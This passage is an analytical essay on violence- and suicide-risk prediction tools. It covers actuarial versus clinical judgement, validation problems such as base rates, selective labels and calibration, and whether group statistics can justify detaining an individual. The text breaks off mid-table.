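In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether a person or a formula is better at combining facts into a prediction. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl report that the formula did at least as well in all of the book's 20 or so studies. By 1996 they had 136 studies on a wide range of subjects, and the formula was almost always equal or better. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a clinician may weigh a previous assault differently from one day to the next.

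On average, statistical prediction had a modest advantage over clinical judgment. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* gives the main figures. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues found statistical prediction about 10% more accurate, with a much larger lead in roughly a third of the comparisons. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies and found a lead of 13% overall and 17% for violent or criminal behaviour.

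The evidence that statistical tools predict violence better than clinicians was weaker than people assumed. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) examined the systematic reviews behind this claim and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and that 89% had serious flaws that put them at high risk of bias. Many used a stand-in for clinical judgment, such as a court's decision, which can depend on much more than a prediction. The follow-up, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), included only studies that directly compared the two. These 31 studies covered 45,673 judgments, and the tools' total scores were still significantly more accurate for both violence and offending in general. Meehl's conclusion therefore holds under a much stricter test, at least for unstructured clinical judgments.

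The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is one such formula. Its developers followed men from a maximum-security psychiatric facility in Ontario and looked for the facts most closely associated with later violence. They settled on twelve, including age at the time of the offence, problems at primary school and a score for psychopathy. Each answer adds or subtracts roughly one point for every five percentage points by which the violent reoffending rate among men with that answer differed from the group's average. A man who was 40 when he committed his offence loses five points, while a man who was 25 gains two. The assessor adds up the points, finds which of nine bands the total falls into, and reads off the share of men in that band who were violent again within seven or ten years.

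Some of the VRAG's scoring rules look strange. A diagnosis of schizophrenia lowers the score by three, and a man who killed his victim scores lower than one whose victim was unhurt. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* compares the actuarial approach to insurance, because only the strength of the correlation matters and nobody has to explain it. The VRAG's developers compared men with schizophrenia to other serious offenders, many of whom had personality disorders, so the lower score does not mean that schizophrenia makes people safer in general. The score is still awkward evidence in a commitment hearing when the disorder the hospital has to prove is schizophrenia, because that diagnosis reduces the estimate of danger.

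Clinicians who use the HCR-20 rate how relevant each factor is to the patient, then make the final judgment themselves. Many of the factors can change, such as whether she is responding to treatment. The clinician also has to describe how violence might come about, who would be at risk and what might prevent it. If the patient made serious threats only after she stopped her medication, the clinician can recommend a plan for the medication in the HCR-20 report, whereas her VRAG score would be the same whether or not she had been taking it when she made them.

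That final judgment doesn't seem to make the prediction worse, although Meehl's findings suggest it would. Palo Alto University describes a 2008 survey of 113 studies in which clinicians' summary ratings predicted about as well as actuarial tools, and later reviews also found little difference between the two approaches. A plausible explanation is that most of the benefit comes from making everyone consider the same relevant facts, and less from adding them up by formula. If so, a hospital can choose whichever approach is more useful for finding ways to avoid detaining someone.

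### How accurate the tools are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review reports AUC figures from three earlier reviews, one by Desmarais and colleagues (2021) and two by Fazel and colleagues (2012 and 2022), all three of which draw on even older studies.

| What the tools predict | AUC | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes before trial, such as rearrest or a missed court date (six tools, including COMPAS and the PSA) | 0.64 to 0.73 | Desmarais and colleagues, 2021 |
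| Reoffending, for use in sentencing (nine tools, studies of more than 500 people) | 0.57 to 0.75 | Fazel and colleagues, 2022 |
| Any offending (average) | 0.66 | Fazel and colleagues, 2012 |
| Violent offending (average) | 0.72 | Fazel and colleagues, 2012 |
| Sexual offending (average) | 0.74 | Fazel and colleagues, 2012 |

A tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks a reoffender below a non-reoffender about 30 times in 100. When Dyevre and Shahvaroughi include the smaller sentencing studies, the range of AUCs widens to 0.42–0.82, and 0.42 is worse than chance. They conclude that the evidence isn't solid enough to show which instruments are the most reliable, or how well any would work outside the place where researchers studied it.

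Statistical tools also wrongly class many people as dangerous. According to Palo Alto University, the 2012 review found that violence tools had an average positive predictive value of 41%, so most of the people they classed as high risk did not go on to commit a violent offence. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* argues that simply calling modern instruments more accurate than clinicians "oversimplifies the issue", and points out that false positives were what damaged the reputation of clinical predictions. The improvement from one in three correct predictions of violence to two in five is small, and even that comparison is loose because the base rates differ. The tools were much better at identifying people who were safe to release, as about 91% of those they classed as low risk committed no violent offence. In a system that detains too many people, that may be the more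 valuable use.

Machine learning has not clearly raised these figures in criminal justice. The comparisons that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, published between 2017 and 2021, had mixed results. Those algorithms used only short lists of facts, so the comparisons do not show how well a current language model would predict harm from a whole case file.

### Judges against an algorithm

Judges' accuracy is harder to measure. They rarely state a probability, and they jail the people who worry them most, so nobody finds out what those people would have done if released. Researchers can't assume that people who were jailed would have behaved like released people with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the record.

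Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) got around part of this problem by using bail cases that a court had assigned to judges at random. Some judges are more lenient than others, but random assignment gives them all a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that two judges each see 100 people. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 miss their court date, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 do. The researchers have an algorithm rank the 90 people whom the lenient judge released, since the outcomes for all of them are known, and count the ten with the highest scores as jailed. If six of those ten were among the 15 who missed court, the remaining 80 include nine who did, three fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail.

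This method cannot cover the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. For them, the researchers simulated outcomes under different assumptions about how much judges knew that was not in the data. In the full simulation, following the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could also reduce racial disparities. But "crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% figure does not estimate how many assaults by people on bail an algorithm would prevent.

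The estimate also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting things that the record leaves out. If they were, the people they released would be safer than their records suggested, and part of the algorithm's apparent success would come from the judges' insight. The estimate further assumes that judges consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, as the law required. A judge may instead release a man so that he can keep his job, knowing that he is a risk. The researchers tested for this using employment and marital status, and their results held up. Finally, the simulation makes the algorithm's choice binding in every case, which no court in the study did.

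Despite these reservations, the study helps show how judges go wrong. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than the next most dangerous. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. It had learned their general approach without the variation from case to case, which supports the view that much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency.

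Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges care about. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, and the others may have made them too. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made these mistakes improved the results, but whether it should replace them in every case depended on how one weighs jailing people against preventing misconduct. That points towards using algorithms selectively, a much narrower conclusion than the headline figures from the 2018 simulation suggest.

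Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared judges' decisions about whether to require cash bail with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple points score that courts already use. The PSA made more errors than the judges and had more false positives. Kleinberg and colleagues' machine-learning model did better, but they built it specially for their data, so its results are weak evidence that the tool a given court uses will work well.

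Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of missing outcomes by giving people and algorithms the same short descriptions of past defendants. In Dressel and Farid (2018), untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. However, they learned after each answer whether they had been right, which no judge does. When Lin and colleagues (2020) withheld this feedback, people did considerably worse. Both experiments probably overstate human accuracy, since the descriptions contained only relevant facts. A real judge also has to consider police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court.

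### From diagnosis to conduct

*Ethics Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Violence Risk Assessment* (2020) makes an optimistic case for AI by comparing violence prediction with radiology. In 2018 an algorithm called CheXNeXt read chest x-rays about as well as experienced radiologists, and it finished 420 images in a minute and a half, while the radiologists needed four hours. The article suggests that AI could do similarly well at predicting violence, since a learning algorithm can keep improving with new cases while the older tools stay fixed. The evidence for AI in medical diagnosis has become stronger since then. Microsoft AI announced in June 2025 that its diagnostic system had outperformed physicians on difficult cases, and in October 2026 it published a study in *Science* with a similar result.

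This is still weak evidence about forecasting conduct. A tumour is either there or not on the day of the x-ray, and a doctor can check with a biopsy. Whether the woman on the ward will attack her brother next month depends partly on later events that no test can detect today, such as whether she stops taking her medication or he comes to visit. It is also harder to improve the algorithm from its mistakes, because if the hospital detains her, no one finds out whether she would have attacked him.

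Rare events are even harder to predict, because even a very accurate algorithm can flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. The 2020 article suggests that an algorithm could learn from every spree killer in the United States, perhaps dozens a year, while a psychiatrist might see fewer than ten in a career. But suppose there are 50 future killers among 250 million adults, and an algorithm finds all of them while wrongly flagging only one in every thousand other people. It would flag about 250,000 harmless people, or 5,000 for each killer. Diagnostic systems don't face such odds when they assess patients who are already sick.

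The results from psychiatric wards and the Danish records show that better information and a suitable outcome to predict can raise the AUC well above 0.7. Language models are most likely to help by reading what the older tools ignore. A Dutch study cited in the 2020 article used clinical notes to predict violence on psychiatric wards, and generally did as well as existing tools or better. A language model could also take into account that the woman's threats all date from one bad week, or that her brother has since moved abroad, neither of which appears in a list of risk factors. But the notes also contain many vivid details that predict very little, and a model could give them too much weight, as judges do with the current charge.

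To test how well a language model predicts harm, researchers would need to give it real files and record its forecasts before the outcomes are known. If they used old cases, the model's training data might include the outcomes. Short descriptions like those in the laboratory experiments would leave out the messy detail that is supposed to give a language model its advantage. Researchers should then compare its forecasts with those of the patients' own clinicians and of a simple regression on the same records. The regression may well be harder to beat than the clinicians, since a simple regression nearly matched the more complex model in the Danish study.

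## Validating a tool for use in coercive decisions

A tool can rank patients by risk better than their doctors do and still be a poor basis for detaining any of them. The AUC measures only the ranking. A hospital that acts on a tool's scores also needs to know how often its flags are correct among the hospital's own patients, and whether acting on them does any good. Suicide prediction is a useful first example because danger to oneself is a standard ground for detention and the models have fairly good AUCs.

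### Rare events and false flags

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The models flagged 45 to 82% of people who self-harmed or died by suicide (sensitivity) and left unflagged 91 to 95% of those who did not (specificity). Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models are too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment, and found them no better than the older risk scales, which many clinical guidelines already advise against using.

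The 82% sensitivity comes from case-control studies, in which researchers select people known to have harmed themselves and compare them with people who have not. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients as a hospital would have to, sensitivity was only 45 to 46%. The AUC for self-harm was also lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.93 in the case-control studies.

Case-control studies can also greatly inflate the positive predictive value, because the researchers choose how common the event is in their sample. One Turkish study in the review used blood counts to distinguish people who had attempted suicide from healthy controls. Almost half of the participants had made an attempt, as had 84% of those the model flagged. In a population where 2% have the event, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about only 11% of the people it flagged.

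Of 1,000 people who leave hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 20 (2%) die by suicide within a year. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, slightly better than the typical cohort result. It flags 10 of the 20 who die. It also flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 people. Only 10 of its 59 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 17%.

The same model gives very different results at other base rates.

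| Event within a year | Base rate | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 2.5 | 50 | 5% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 80 | 42 | 66% |

The model flags 50% of people with the event and 5% of people without it, so a flag multiplies the odds of the event by ten. Statisticians call this multiplier the positive likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 2%, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 10:49.

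The 66% in the last row does not show that a model is accurate enough to justify detention, because it covers a whole year, while a doctor deciding whether to detain someone is usually worried about the next few days or weeks. According to Spittal and colleagues, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. At that four-week base rate, even a model with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what the studies typically found, would be right about only 30% of the people it flagged.

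A low-risk label is not very informative either. In the example with a 2% base rate, the model does not flag 941 people, and ten of them die. Their risk is about 1%, half the average, but they account for half the deaths. Spittal and colleagues worry that these labels falsely reassure staff and distract them from basic care, such as assessing every self-harm patient properly and arranging follow-up.

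Supporters of these models reply that a low predictive value matters much less if the response is mild. If the hospital phones all 59 flagged people and offers them an appointment, 49 of them get a call they did not need, and anyone can decline. A simulation discussed in the review found that this kind of contact could be cost-effective with a sensitivity of just 17%, if the specificity was 95%. The models also concentrate risk. In one American study, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores came before 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days. (Even so, a suicide followed only about 0.3% of those visits.)

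Spittal and colleagues object that most people who later harm themselves score below the cut-off and would miss out on help. They would rather offer an assessment and proven aftercare to everyone treated for self-harm. That seems right where a service has enough staff. Where it doesn't have enough, someone has to choose whom to call first, and a score may well be better than chance or the order of arrival.

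The supporters' reply does not apply to detention. Detaining the same 59 people would mean 49 needless detentions to prevent at most ten deaths. It would prevent all ten only if detention stopped every suicide for a whole year, which no ordinary hospital stay could do. A court that requires harm to be likely also could not accept a risk of 17%, even though many people would accept that ratio when the harm is death.

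### Calibration at the top of the scale

A hospital that uses a cut-off needs the predicted probabilities to be accurate. The Danish model of involuntary admission seems adequately calibrated at low risks, but Perfalk and colleagues stopped their calibration plots at 20% because too few patients had higher predictions to give a stable estimate. This is not a serious problem for their intended use, in which staff offer flagged patients a crisis plan that records in advance what should happen if the patient becomes very ill. They doubt that anyone would set the cut-off for offering one above 20%.

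Detention requires a much higher risk, and the test data give only a rough idea of how well the model is calibrated there. An involuntary admission followed 32 of the 61 highest-scoring discharges (the top 1%) within six months. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 65%. So even the model's highest scores may not mean that an involuntary admission is more likely than not, let alone that the patient will hurt someone.

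The Danish study also shows how much an AUC depends on which patients the researchers include. Perfalk and colleagues excluded anyone with an involuntary admission in the previous two years, because clinicians already know those patients are at risk. When they included them, the AUC in cross-validation (repeated tests on held-back parts of the training data) rose from 0.79 to 0.91, mainly because the model identified these already known patients. A vendor could raise its reported AUC in the same way.

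### Testing the tool where it will be used

A model can fail when used at another hospital, even if its developers tested it carefully. The Mental Health Research Network, a group of American health systems, used data from about 20 million visits to build models that predict suicide attempts. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied these models unchanged to more than 750,000 visits at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in specialist mental health care. The models flagged 25% of the primary care visits that came before an attempt, but only 3% of those in specialist care.

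Differences between the two populations might explain some of this. A suicide attempt followed 0.15% of visits at UMass, compared with 0.44% in the original data, and a larger share of UMass patients were white. When the researchers retrained the models on local records, the AUC rose to as much as 0.76 in primary care and 0.92 in specialist care. These figures may be too high, because the researchers split the data by visit rather than by patient. The same person could appear in both the training data and the test data, so a model could do well partly by using patterns specific to that person. Perfalk and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of a patient's records in either the training data or the test data.

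A model can fail even when it is moved between departments. One model that Josselyn and colleagues trained on specialist visits was tested on primary care visits in the same health system. Its AUC was 0.79, so it still ranked patients fairly well, but it did not catch a single suicide attempt. Its probabilities were probably so low in the new setting that almost nobody reached the cut-off. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed this failure.

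No one has tested the Danish model outside the Central Denmark Region, and Perfalk and colleagues expect it to do worse in other hospitals unless someone retrains it there. Some of its predictors are hard to understand even within the region. In the simpler of their two models, the word "Thursday" in a patient's notes lowers the predicted risk. That may reflect a local routine, such as the day patients go home on leave, which may differ at another hospital.

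### Outcomes that nobody sees

Validating a tool means comparing its predictions with what happened, but nobody learns what a detained patient would have done if released. Only people who were not detained have outcomes to compare with their scores, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 patients have a high score and doctors detain the 60 who worry them most. Of the 40 they release, four harm someone, so researchers who studied only the released patients would estimate the risk at 10%. But if 18 of the 60 detained patients would have harmed someone if released, the true risk for the whole group is 22%. If the doctors' worries had nothing to do with risk, 10% would be about right. The hospital cannot tell from its records which of these is true.

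Effective help causes a similar problem. If staff support the patients a tool flags, and the support works, the tool will seem to have been wrong about them. Retraining the model on those records will then teach it to rate such patients as low risk, and the next version may stop flagging them.

The random assignment of judges in the bail research partly solves this problem, but many validation studies do not address it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of a Virginia sentencing tool in which researchers assumed that jailed people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. The bail researchers avoided that assumption. A psychiatric hospital could come closer to the bail studies by comparing patients who arrived when a strict doctor was on duty with those who arrived when a lenient one was, provided that chance decided which doctor they saw.

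The Danish model makes its prediction on the day a voluntary patient goes home. If a doctor stopped a patient from leaving, there was no discharge that day, so the data have no record of how she would have managed outside. The model has therefore been trained only on cases where doctors were willing to let the patient go. Its accuracy is unknown for patients whose doctors are thinking of keeping them in, and those are the patients for whom a coercive use would need it.

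### Outcomes that stand in for other outcomes

Even when researchers can observe an outcome, it may not be the one that matters. Most criminal justice tools predict rearrest or reconviction, because nobody has a complete record of crimes. A person is arrested only if someone reports or notices the crime and the police find a suspect, so the figures depend on the amount of policing as well as on people's behavior. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of outcomes that depend less on the police, such as missed court dates. But missing a court date is weak evidence that someone is dangerous, so this outcome is less relevant to detention, even though it is easier to measure.

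Doctors and other officials decide whether to admit someone involuntarily. In Perfalk and colleagues' test data, the Danish model flagged 301 discharges, and an involuntary admission followed 109 of them (36%). (A patient discharged several times counts more than once.) Each of these admissions required a patient in some kind of crisis, but also someone who raised the alarm and a doctor who thought the legal grounds were met.

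The second part probably varies. *Functional, Contextual, and Interventional Drivers of Formal Coercion* (Daguman, Yoxall and colleagues, 2026) cites research on 31 German psychiatric hospitals in which much of the difference in coercion rates probably reflected how each institution worked. In the paper's own study of three Australian wards, the factors most closely linked to coercion included whether an incident was directed at nurses and which calming techniques staff had used. *Predicting involuntary hospitalization in psychiatry* (Silva, Gholam and colleagues, 2021) found that who had referred the patient was one predictor of involuntary admission in Switzerland.

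A model trained on coercive decisions can learn what clinicians do as well as what patients need. The Danish model's most important predictors include an earlier detention during a voluntary stay, coercion because of danger, and the word "police" in the notes. Perfalk and colleagues reasonably interpret words like "police" as signs of severe illness, but these words also reflect how other people have responded to the patient. If two women are equally ill but an unusually cautious doctor once detained one of them, that woman will probably get the higher score. If a second doctor sees the score and detains her again, the new detention will count as a correct prediction and raise her score the next time.

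Whether this is a flaw depends on how the hospital uses the score. If the aim is to spare patients an involuntary admission, involuntary admission is the right outcome to predict, whatever causes it. A patient who is likely to be detained because her local hospital is quick to detain people could benefit from a crisis plan as much as anyone else. Involuntary admission becomes a proxy only when someone treats the score as evidence that a patient is dangerous or unable to manage at home. To support that claim, researchers would have to test the model against outcomes that don't depend on a decision to detain, such as violence reported in interviews with patients and their families.

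### Change over time

A model that performs well when first tested may become less accurate within a few years. Perfalk and colleagues trained versions of their model on records up to a certain year and tested them on the years that followed. Most gradually became less accurate, although versions trained on more years of data lost less accuracy. A new system for recording diagnoses in 2019 and the pandemic in 2020 probably contributed to the decline. The researchers say that any hospital using the model should keep monitoring and recalibrating it.

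A change in the law is likely to affect a model of this kind more, because it changes the outcome the model predicts. If England and Wales detain fewer people under their stricter new criteria, a model trained on admissions under the old criteria will predict too many, an error that monitoring the AUC alone could miss.

### Whether acting on a score helps

An accurate tool can be useless if staff cannot act effectively on its results. The only good way to find out whether a tool helps is a trial in which some wards or clinicians use it and others do not. Three such trials in psychiatry tested structured risk assessment, but none involved machine learning.

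Abderhalden and colleagues (2008) ran a trial on 14 acute psychiatric wards in Switzerland. They randomly assigned some wards to use a short violence checklist or continue as usual, and let the others choose. On the checklist wards, nurses scored new patients during their first days in hospital, and the team had to consider preventive measures for anyone at high risk. Severe aggressive incidents fell by 41% and coercive measures by 27%, while little changed on the control wards.

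Van de Sande and colleagues (2011) followed 597 patients on four Dutch acute wards for 40 weeks. The two wards that used structured risk scales had 68% fewer aggressive incidents than the two that relied on clinical judgment, and their patients spent 45% less time in seclusion. The number of patients put in seclusion did not fall, so the main benefit was shorter seclusion. With only two wards on each side, some of the difference could come from the wards themselves, such as a calmer team or a better building.

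In the third trial, Troquete and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 58 case managers in Dutch forensic outpatient care, who had 632 clients between them, to provide either usual care or a structured risk assessment that they discussed with the client when planning care. The share of clients with a violent or criminal incident fell from 22% to 15% over the study, but the two groups did not differ significantly. About a third of the clients who should have had the assessment never received it, which would have made any benefit harder to detect.

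The difference may be due to how soon staff could act. A nurse who sees a patient's score rise can talk to him, move him somewhere quieter or offer medication within hours, while a case manager may not see the client again for weeks. Staff on the Swiss wards also had to consider prevention for every high-risk patient, so the checklist may have worked mainly by prompting that discussion. If so, a more accurate algorithm that only displayed a number might achieve less than the six-item paper checklist.

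These trials are the best evidence that risk assessment can reduce coercion, and in all of them staff used the results to plan care. They do not show that detaining people with high scores makes anyone safer. A tool also might not change decisions at all, as a randomized trial of the PSA in American pretrial courts found no significant effect on errors. A trial of the Danish model would need to count involuntary admissions and harm to patients and others. Researchers should also ask patients whether they felt pressured, since a ward could reduce its formal detentions by pressuring more people into agreeing to stay.

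### Approval, monitoring and withdrawal

Public agencies often announce a tool before anyone outside can check it. Michigan's prison system planned to begin piloting a new method for classifying prisoners on December 1, 2026. A prisoner's security level affects how freely he can move, how closely staff supervise him and which courses he can take. The new method, developed with the nonprofit Recidiviz, uses continually updated data instead of information collected at fixed intervals. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the state expects the method to predict future violence about 30% more accurately but has not explained how it calculated that figure.

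A claim that a new system is "30% more accurate" than the old one could mean several things. If ten of every 100 prisoners flagged by the old system become violent, it might mean that 13 of every 100 flagged by the new one do, which still leaves 87 false positives. It might also mean that total errors fall by 30%, or that the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.78, which would be a very large gain. To assess the claim, an outsider would need to know the outcome being predicted, the base rate, the cut-off and the old system's results on the same prisoners.

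To its credit, Michigan is running a pilot and says it will review the results before deciding on wider use. The pilot will have its own selective-label problem, because close supervision gives high-security prisoners fewer chances to be violent and staff more chances to notice violence. A published study would let others see how the state dealt with this. There is a precedent in New Mexico, where Severson, Guerin and colleagues (2024) examined the prison classification system for the state's corrections department in *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study*.

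American agencies now have some guidance on how to approve and monitor these tools. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), from a nonpartisan national task force, includes a protocol for prohibited systems, a procurement guide and a tool for ongoing monitoring. It also has separate guidance for systems already in use, which matters because many risk tools entered service long before such standards existed. In September 2026 the task force added three worked examples. One, listed in the Council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), covers AI classification tools in state prisons. The framework is advisory, and agencies that ignore it face no penalty from the task force.

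A Dutch case shows what can go wrong without monitoring. Dutch probation officers use the OXREC tool to estimate the risk that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend, and they consider the result when advising prosecutors and courts. In early 2026 the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), an investigation of this and three other tools. The Inspectorate found three faults in the OXREC software that had kept it from producing correct predictions since its introduction in 2018. Using computer simulations, it estimated that about 21% of people would have been in a different risk category, usually a higher one, if the software had worked as intended.

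The formula was public and fairly simple, but this transparency did not prevent the error. Researchers could have validated the published formula and still missed the error, because the fault was in the program that officers used. A basic check would have been to compare some hand-calculated scores with the program's output, and to repeat this after every update. The Inspectorate also found that the tools rested on outdated data from other settings and populations, and that the probation service had no consistent policy for validating them. Two of the three tools for sex offenders had never been validated on Dutch offenders, and the evidence for the third dated from 1995 to 2002.

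The Inspectorate recommended fixing OXREC as soon as possible and suspending it if that could not be done quickly. The probation service warned that a suspension would seriously disrupt its work. This problem is common when withdrawing a tool, because an organisation that has built its routines around a score may no longer have another way of doing the job. The service eventually suspended OXREC and intends to bring it back after making the improvements. An agency would be better prepared to withdraw a tool if it decided, before introducing it, which results would make the agency stop using it, and kept staff in practice at working without it.

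Some of these duties may depend on whether a tool counts as AI. The Inspectorate considers OXREC a high-risk AI system under the EU's AI Act, subject to the Act's requirements from 2030. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, use OXREC to examine where traditional statistics end and AI begins. Michigan does not describe its classification tool as AI. But a faulty points score can keep someone in a stricter prison just as a faulty neural network can, so it makes more sense to base the testing requirements on what the score is used for than on whether the tool counts as AI.

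Withdrawing a tool also does not help people it has already scored wrongly. The Inspectorate did not investigate how much the wrong OXREC scores had affected probation advice, or how courts had weighed that advice. Compared with the correct formula, most of the errors understated a person's risk, but some overstated it, and the people whose risk was overstated may have faced stricter conditions. To find and tell them, the probation service would need to have kept the original answers and software version behind each score so that it could recalculate the old cases.

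## Whether statistics about a group can justify coercing an individual

Suppose a hospital has validated a risk tool on its own patients and found that 30% of those with the woman's score seriously harm someone within six months. Her lawyer could accept that figure and still argue that the score alone cannot justify detaining her, because detention requires evidence about her and the score only measures how often people who resemble her in certain ways have caused harm.

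Some kinds of coercion don't require evidence about the particular person. In an epidemic, a government may quarantine everyone who arrives on a certain flight, although most of them are probably healthy and nobody has examined them. But a quarantine is usually short, treats all the passengers alike and implies nothing bad about any of them. A commitment order can last for months and labels one person as dangerous. The lawyer's demand is more plausible there, and many scholars of statistical evidence in court have tried to explain why.

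### Gatecrashers and prisoners

The best-known example comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) gives a version in which a thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten of them bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who was in the crowd. The probability that he got in without paying is 99%, and a civil court normally requires only a probability above 50%, yet most people feel that John should not lose on this evidence.

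The prison-yard case raises the same difficulty for criminal law. Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 attack the guards, and no evidence shows which one held back. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict one picked at random. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) cites a 1969 survey in which more than two thirds of judges translated "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability of 95% or less. However, courts routinely strike down attempts to define the standard as a probability, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

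If these reactions are right, a court can find it very probable that a defendant is responsible and still lack something it needs for a verdict. Thomson thinks it lacks a causal connection between the evidence and the act. In her example, a weaving cab makes a driver swerve and crash at night, and the only evidence against the Red Cab company is that it runs six of every ten cabs in town. That share has no causal link to the accident. A witness who saw a red cab would supply one, because the colour of the cab would explain what the witness saw. A drunken party that Red Cab gave for its drivers that evening would also supply one, because it could explain the accident. So would a second crash four blocks away by a red cab with a drunk driver, because his drunkenness could explain both crashes.

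Enoch and colleagues instead ask what the court would have believed if John had bought a ticket. The share of gatecrashers in the crowd would have been almost the same, so the court would still have found against him. A video that shows John climbing the fence is better evidence, because it probably wouldn't show him if he had paid. They call a belief "sensitive" if the person would probably not have held it had it been false.

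However, they do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose, for their children, between a legal system with the more respectable kind of evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism, a charge they return to in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. They distrust statistics for a practical reason, which is that convicting people on statistics weakens their incentive to obey the law. If a court will convict John whether or not he buys a ticket, he has little reason to buy one instead of climbing the fence.

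The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge, which bare statistics about a crowd cannot provide. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, objects that Moss's account depends on a moral rule about when people must keep in mind that someone may be an exception to a generalisation. Even if that rule is right, it is unclear how much it helps the woman, because a court that puts her risk at 30% has already allowed a 70% chance that she will harm nobody. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) follows Enoch and colleagues in holding that arguments from knowledge, which do not concern accuracy, do not straightforwardly show that statistics should be insufficient for legal responsibility.

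### From past acts to forecasts

A ticket stub or a camera might show whether John paid, but there can be no record yet of an attack that may happen next month. The causal links Thomson looks for can still exist. If the woman has stopped taking her medication, that could cause an attack. A belief that her brother is poisoning her could cause both the threats she has made and a future attack.

Thomson also thinks that a jury needs something close to a guarantee before it declares someone guilty, and that this need grows as a mistake becomes more serious. No forecast of human behaviour comes with a guarantee, so a court that applied this demand to commitment would have to release everyone, including people whose psychiatrists never used a tool. But the court can rely on Monahan and Wexler's distinction and find only that the woman's risk is about 30%, which data about groups can support.

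The sensitivity test is also easier to meet when the claim is about risk. A score that includes recent threats would have been lower if the woman had made none, but a score calculated only from age and postcode would have been the same however she had behaved.

In one respect, a commitment hearing is closer to the stadium case than a trial is. Schauer (2021) points out in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* that real trials start with a particular robbery or assault, rather than with a defendant who may have done some unspecified thing. A commitment hearing starts with a person, and the harm the hospital fears often has no date, place or victim. If the hospital had to specify the harm, such as an attack on the brother within weeks of discharge, it would need evidence about this woman and this brother, and a general violence score would obviously be only part of the case.

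Enoch and colleagues suggest that statistics may not arouse the same suspicion when they are used to decide on precautions against harm. Involuntary commitment is a precaution, but it can take away as much of a person's liberty as a criminal sentence, so the suspicion seems reasonable here too.

### The margin of error for one person

In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke raised a separate, mathematical objection, that actuarial tools are too imprecise to use on individuals. One of their examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), whose developers had followed 618 men. In the fifth of its nine risk bands, 41 of 116 men (35%) were violent again. Hart and colleagues calculated a margin of error of 27 to 44% for the men in that band as a group, but 3 to 91% for any one man, and concluded that the results for individuals were "virtually meaningless".

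They got the second range by putting a sample size of one into a standard formula for proportions. In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Imrey and Dawid (2015) explain why this does not work. The formula needs the share of the sample that was violent, and in a sample of one man that share can only be 0% or 100%, not 35%. The formula is also unreliable for tiny samples. If the true risk is 20%, a supposed 95% range from a sample of one contains the true figure only 80% of the time. More fundamentally, a smaller sample gives a rougher estimate of the group's rate, not an estimate of a particular member's risk.

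Uncertainty about whether a given man will be violent is different from uncertainty about his group's rate of violence, as larger hypothetical samples from the same band show. The wide range looks plausible because of the first kind of uncertainty.

| Men followed | Violent again | Likely range for the group's rate | How often "he won't be violent" is wrong |
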